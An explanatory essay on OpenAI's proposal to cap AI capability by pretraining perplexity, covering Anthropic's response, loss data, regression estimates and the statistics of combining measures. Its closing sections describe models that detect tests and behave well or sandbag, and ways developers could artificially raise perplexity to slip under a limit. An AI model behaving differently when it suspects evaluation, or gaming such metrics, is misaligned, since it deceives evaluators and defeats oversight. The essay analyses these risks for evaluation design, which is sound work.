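In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for industry-wide limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that a developer would have to show it has enough safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. The proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

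The suggested yardstick is perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training:

loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the actual next word)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a lower score is better. Models actually predict tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for the measure and reports the company's own scores.

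Perplexity has advantages over a benchmark. It has no fixed set of questions for models to master. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that it has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Its sampling error can also be tiny, given enough unseen text.

The comparison with IQ is weak, however. An IQ score gives a person's place among other people, but perplexity doesn't compare a model with people, even though the proposed limits are supposed to be relative to them. Someone would have to work out which abilities come with which perplexity score, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted this.

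Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, for instance for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he saw drawbacks in using it for a limit. Loss doesn't measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which rewards for good results teach them to write code and solve scientific problems. According to Lorica, Kaplan also warned that a limit would push developers to get more out of that stage, and that they could use the delay to find better ways to train models.

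The first objection has striking evidence behind it. The Chinese commentator 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives these figures for OpenAI's models from Kaplan's reply, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If the limit were a loss of 0.89, GPT-4.5 would need extra safeguards and o3 would not, even though o3 scores 12 points higher. The loss figures may well be precise, but they rank the two models in the wrong order for this purpose, which a narrower error band wouldn't change. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit on loss would have registered almost none of the progress from reasoning models.

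Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under such a limit. It fits a straight-line formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models from January 2025 to July 2026, predicting a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% band 4.8 to 9.0), which is 52% (band 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models overall. A cap on perplexity could therefore at most roughly halve the speed of progress. At 6.9 points a year, models under a cap would still gain 20 points, the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, in about three years.

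Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models, and 19 models is a small sample. The estimate may also be too low under a cap, because developers who can't improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, as Kaplan fears. Ivanov points out that halving the speed could still be better than doing nothing, and might be the right amount.

Developers might also get around a limit by making a model's perplexity artificially high. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could be extremely capable otherwise. Less obvious tricks might be hard to detect. Mowshowitz notes that even honest scores are difficult to compare between companies, because models split text into different tokens and are trained on different data. Some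 critics also worried that OpenAI had measured perplexity on code, because newer models are trained on more of it. Ivanov found that code, web text and a mixture of other texts gave similar results for his models.

Perplexity could still serve as an early warning, because a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan mentions limits based on loss "and other measurements" when he describes Pachocki's plan, so their positions are closer than the headlines suggest. According to 极客慢生活, Kaplan wants any limit to also be based on a model's capability after all its training and its tendency to evade monitoring.

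Using several measures raises the problem of how to combine them, as with Smith's five scores. If a limit applies as soon as any one of ten measures crosses its cutoff, and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless model will trigger the limit about 40% of the time. Averaging the ten would reduce false alarms but could hide one dangerous ability among nine ordinary ones. When the aim is to rule out danger, a false alarm is usually better than a missed dangerous ability, because a developer can investigate the alarm.

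### Models that suspect a test

An error band applies to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way there as in the test. A model that detects signs of a test may behave differently. It might avoid harmful actions it would take elsewhere, or fail on purpose at a dangerous task, which researchers call sandbagging. The size of this difference can't be calculated from the test results.

People who give IQ tests in capital cases face a similar problem, because a prisoner who may escape execution by scoring low has a reason to do badly. In *Moore*, the Texas court used that reason, among others, to discount the lower part of Moore's error band. The Supreme Court rejected this, holding that other sources of error can't narrow the band. Similarly, if a model suspects it is being tested, its result is more uncertain, but we still don't know what the true result would have been.

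Suppose a model goes through 300 safety trials without a failure, but recognises 270 of them as tests and behaves well in those for that reason. Only the other 30 are evidence about ordinary use, so the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to 9.5%. If it recognises all 300, the trials set no limit at all. Another 3,000 trials of the same kind would not help, because the model would recognise those as tests too.

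The EU code asks developers to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators. Developers can make tests look more like real work, or check whether results change when the model has stronger or weaker clues that it is being tested. If a model fails 0% of the obvious tests and 4% of the realistic ones, the error band around the first result could not have revealed that difference. Developers still can't be sure that the realistic tests were realistic enough, so they also need records of what the model does in actual use.
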